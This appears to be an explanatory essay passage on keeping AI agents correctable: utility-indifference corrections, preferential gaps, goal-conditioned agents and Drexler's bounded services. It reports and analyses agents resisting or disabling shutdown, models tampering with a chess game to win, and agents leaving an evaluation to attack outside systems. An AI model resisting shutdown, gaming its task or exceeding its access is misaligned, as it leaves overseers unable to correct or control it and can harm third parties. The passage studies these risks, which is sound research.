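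A correction could make the two values equal. In this example it would subtract 0.009 from the value of shutting down, so that both options are worth 0.99. In the talk, Yudkowsky explained why this doesn't work either. The correction is the difference between the best the robot can do at each task, so it changes when the robot's abilities do. If damage to the shutdown system reduces the best value of shutting down from 0.999 to 0.2, the correction becomes 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, and the total is again 0.99. The robot therefore loses nothing when its shutdown system stops working, and has no reason to maintain it. It behaves as if it had only the cauldron function and nobody would ever press the button. In 2016 Yudkowsky called combining two functions in this way an open problem.

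Thornley, who defended preferential gaps against the money-pump argument, has since proposed using them to keep agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that has no preference between being shut down earlier and later won't give anything up to bring about either. As with the trips to Austin and Boston, slightly improving one option doesn't create a preference. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in grid worlds to behave this way, but that is far from enough to show that the method would work for an AGI.

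A goal-conditioned agent doesn't automatically have a reason to influence changes to its goal. In the usual training, the goal is drawn at random, so the agent is never rewarded for influencing it. An agent that judges each action only by the current task, and expects that task to last, has no reason to consider the next one. It could still disable the button by accident, like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent. An agent does have a reason to influence the change if it compares futures in which it has different goals, or if it wants its present goal to succeed after the change. Designers can avoid the first case by not rewarding an agent for its total across tasks. The second is harder to avoid in long tasks, because a new instruction may prevent the agent from finishing the old task. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent competent at long tasks will know a lot about the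 effects of its actions. If its world contains the button, this knowledge may well include what happens when someone presses it.

### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler doubts that advanced AI needs to consist of agents with lasting goals. Companies mostly develop AI to provide particular services, such as translating a document or designing a part. Each service has a limited job, a limited budget and a deadline. Drexler argues that a large enough collection of services could do everything that an AGI could. The collection could also learn new tasks, because existing services could develop new ones. For a bridge, one service could propose designs, another test them and a third estimate their cost, with people choosing between the results. A service might well maximise an explicit utility function while it searches for the cheapest safe design, but its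 job ends when it delivers that design.

This is close to chaosmage's idea on a larger scale, with general intelligence in the whole collection and utility functions in its parts. Drexler's account also gives a clear answer to the fire-alarm problem, since people and institutions decide which services to run and when to stop them. He doesn't claim that this makes AI completely safe, because people can still use the services to do harm.

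Critics reply that many of the most useful tasks can't be isolated from the rest of the world. Designing a bridge has a natural end, but running a construction company for five years involves staff, suppliers, courts and competitors, and nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Dividing the job between services works well only if each part is roughly utility independent of the others, and in a company the best design may depend on next month's cash. The writer Gwern Branwen also argues that customers will prefer systems that act over systems that only advise, because waiting for human approval is slow and systems that choose their own actions can learn more from the results. Drexler can answer that companies already divide such work between departments with limited authority, but those departments consist of people who notice when a task has begun to cause trouble elsewhere.

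An agent with a narrow goal can still use a wide range of means to reach it. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models, when told to beat a strong chess program, tampered with the game instead of playing by the rules. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had left their assigned evaluation and attacked an outside company's systems. In both cases people had chosen a task that had an end point.

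A chess program that can only submit moves has to follow the rules, but an agent with access to the computer running the game could break them, and a utility function that counts only wins gives it no reason not to. Drexler's services therefore need limits on their access as well as their tasks. Such limits barely hinder a translation service, but a service that runs a company can't do its job without access to bank accounts, contracts and people.
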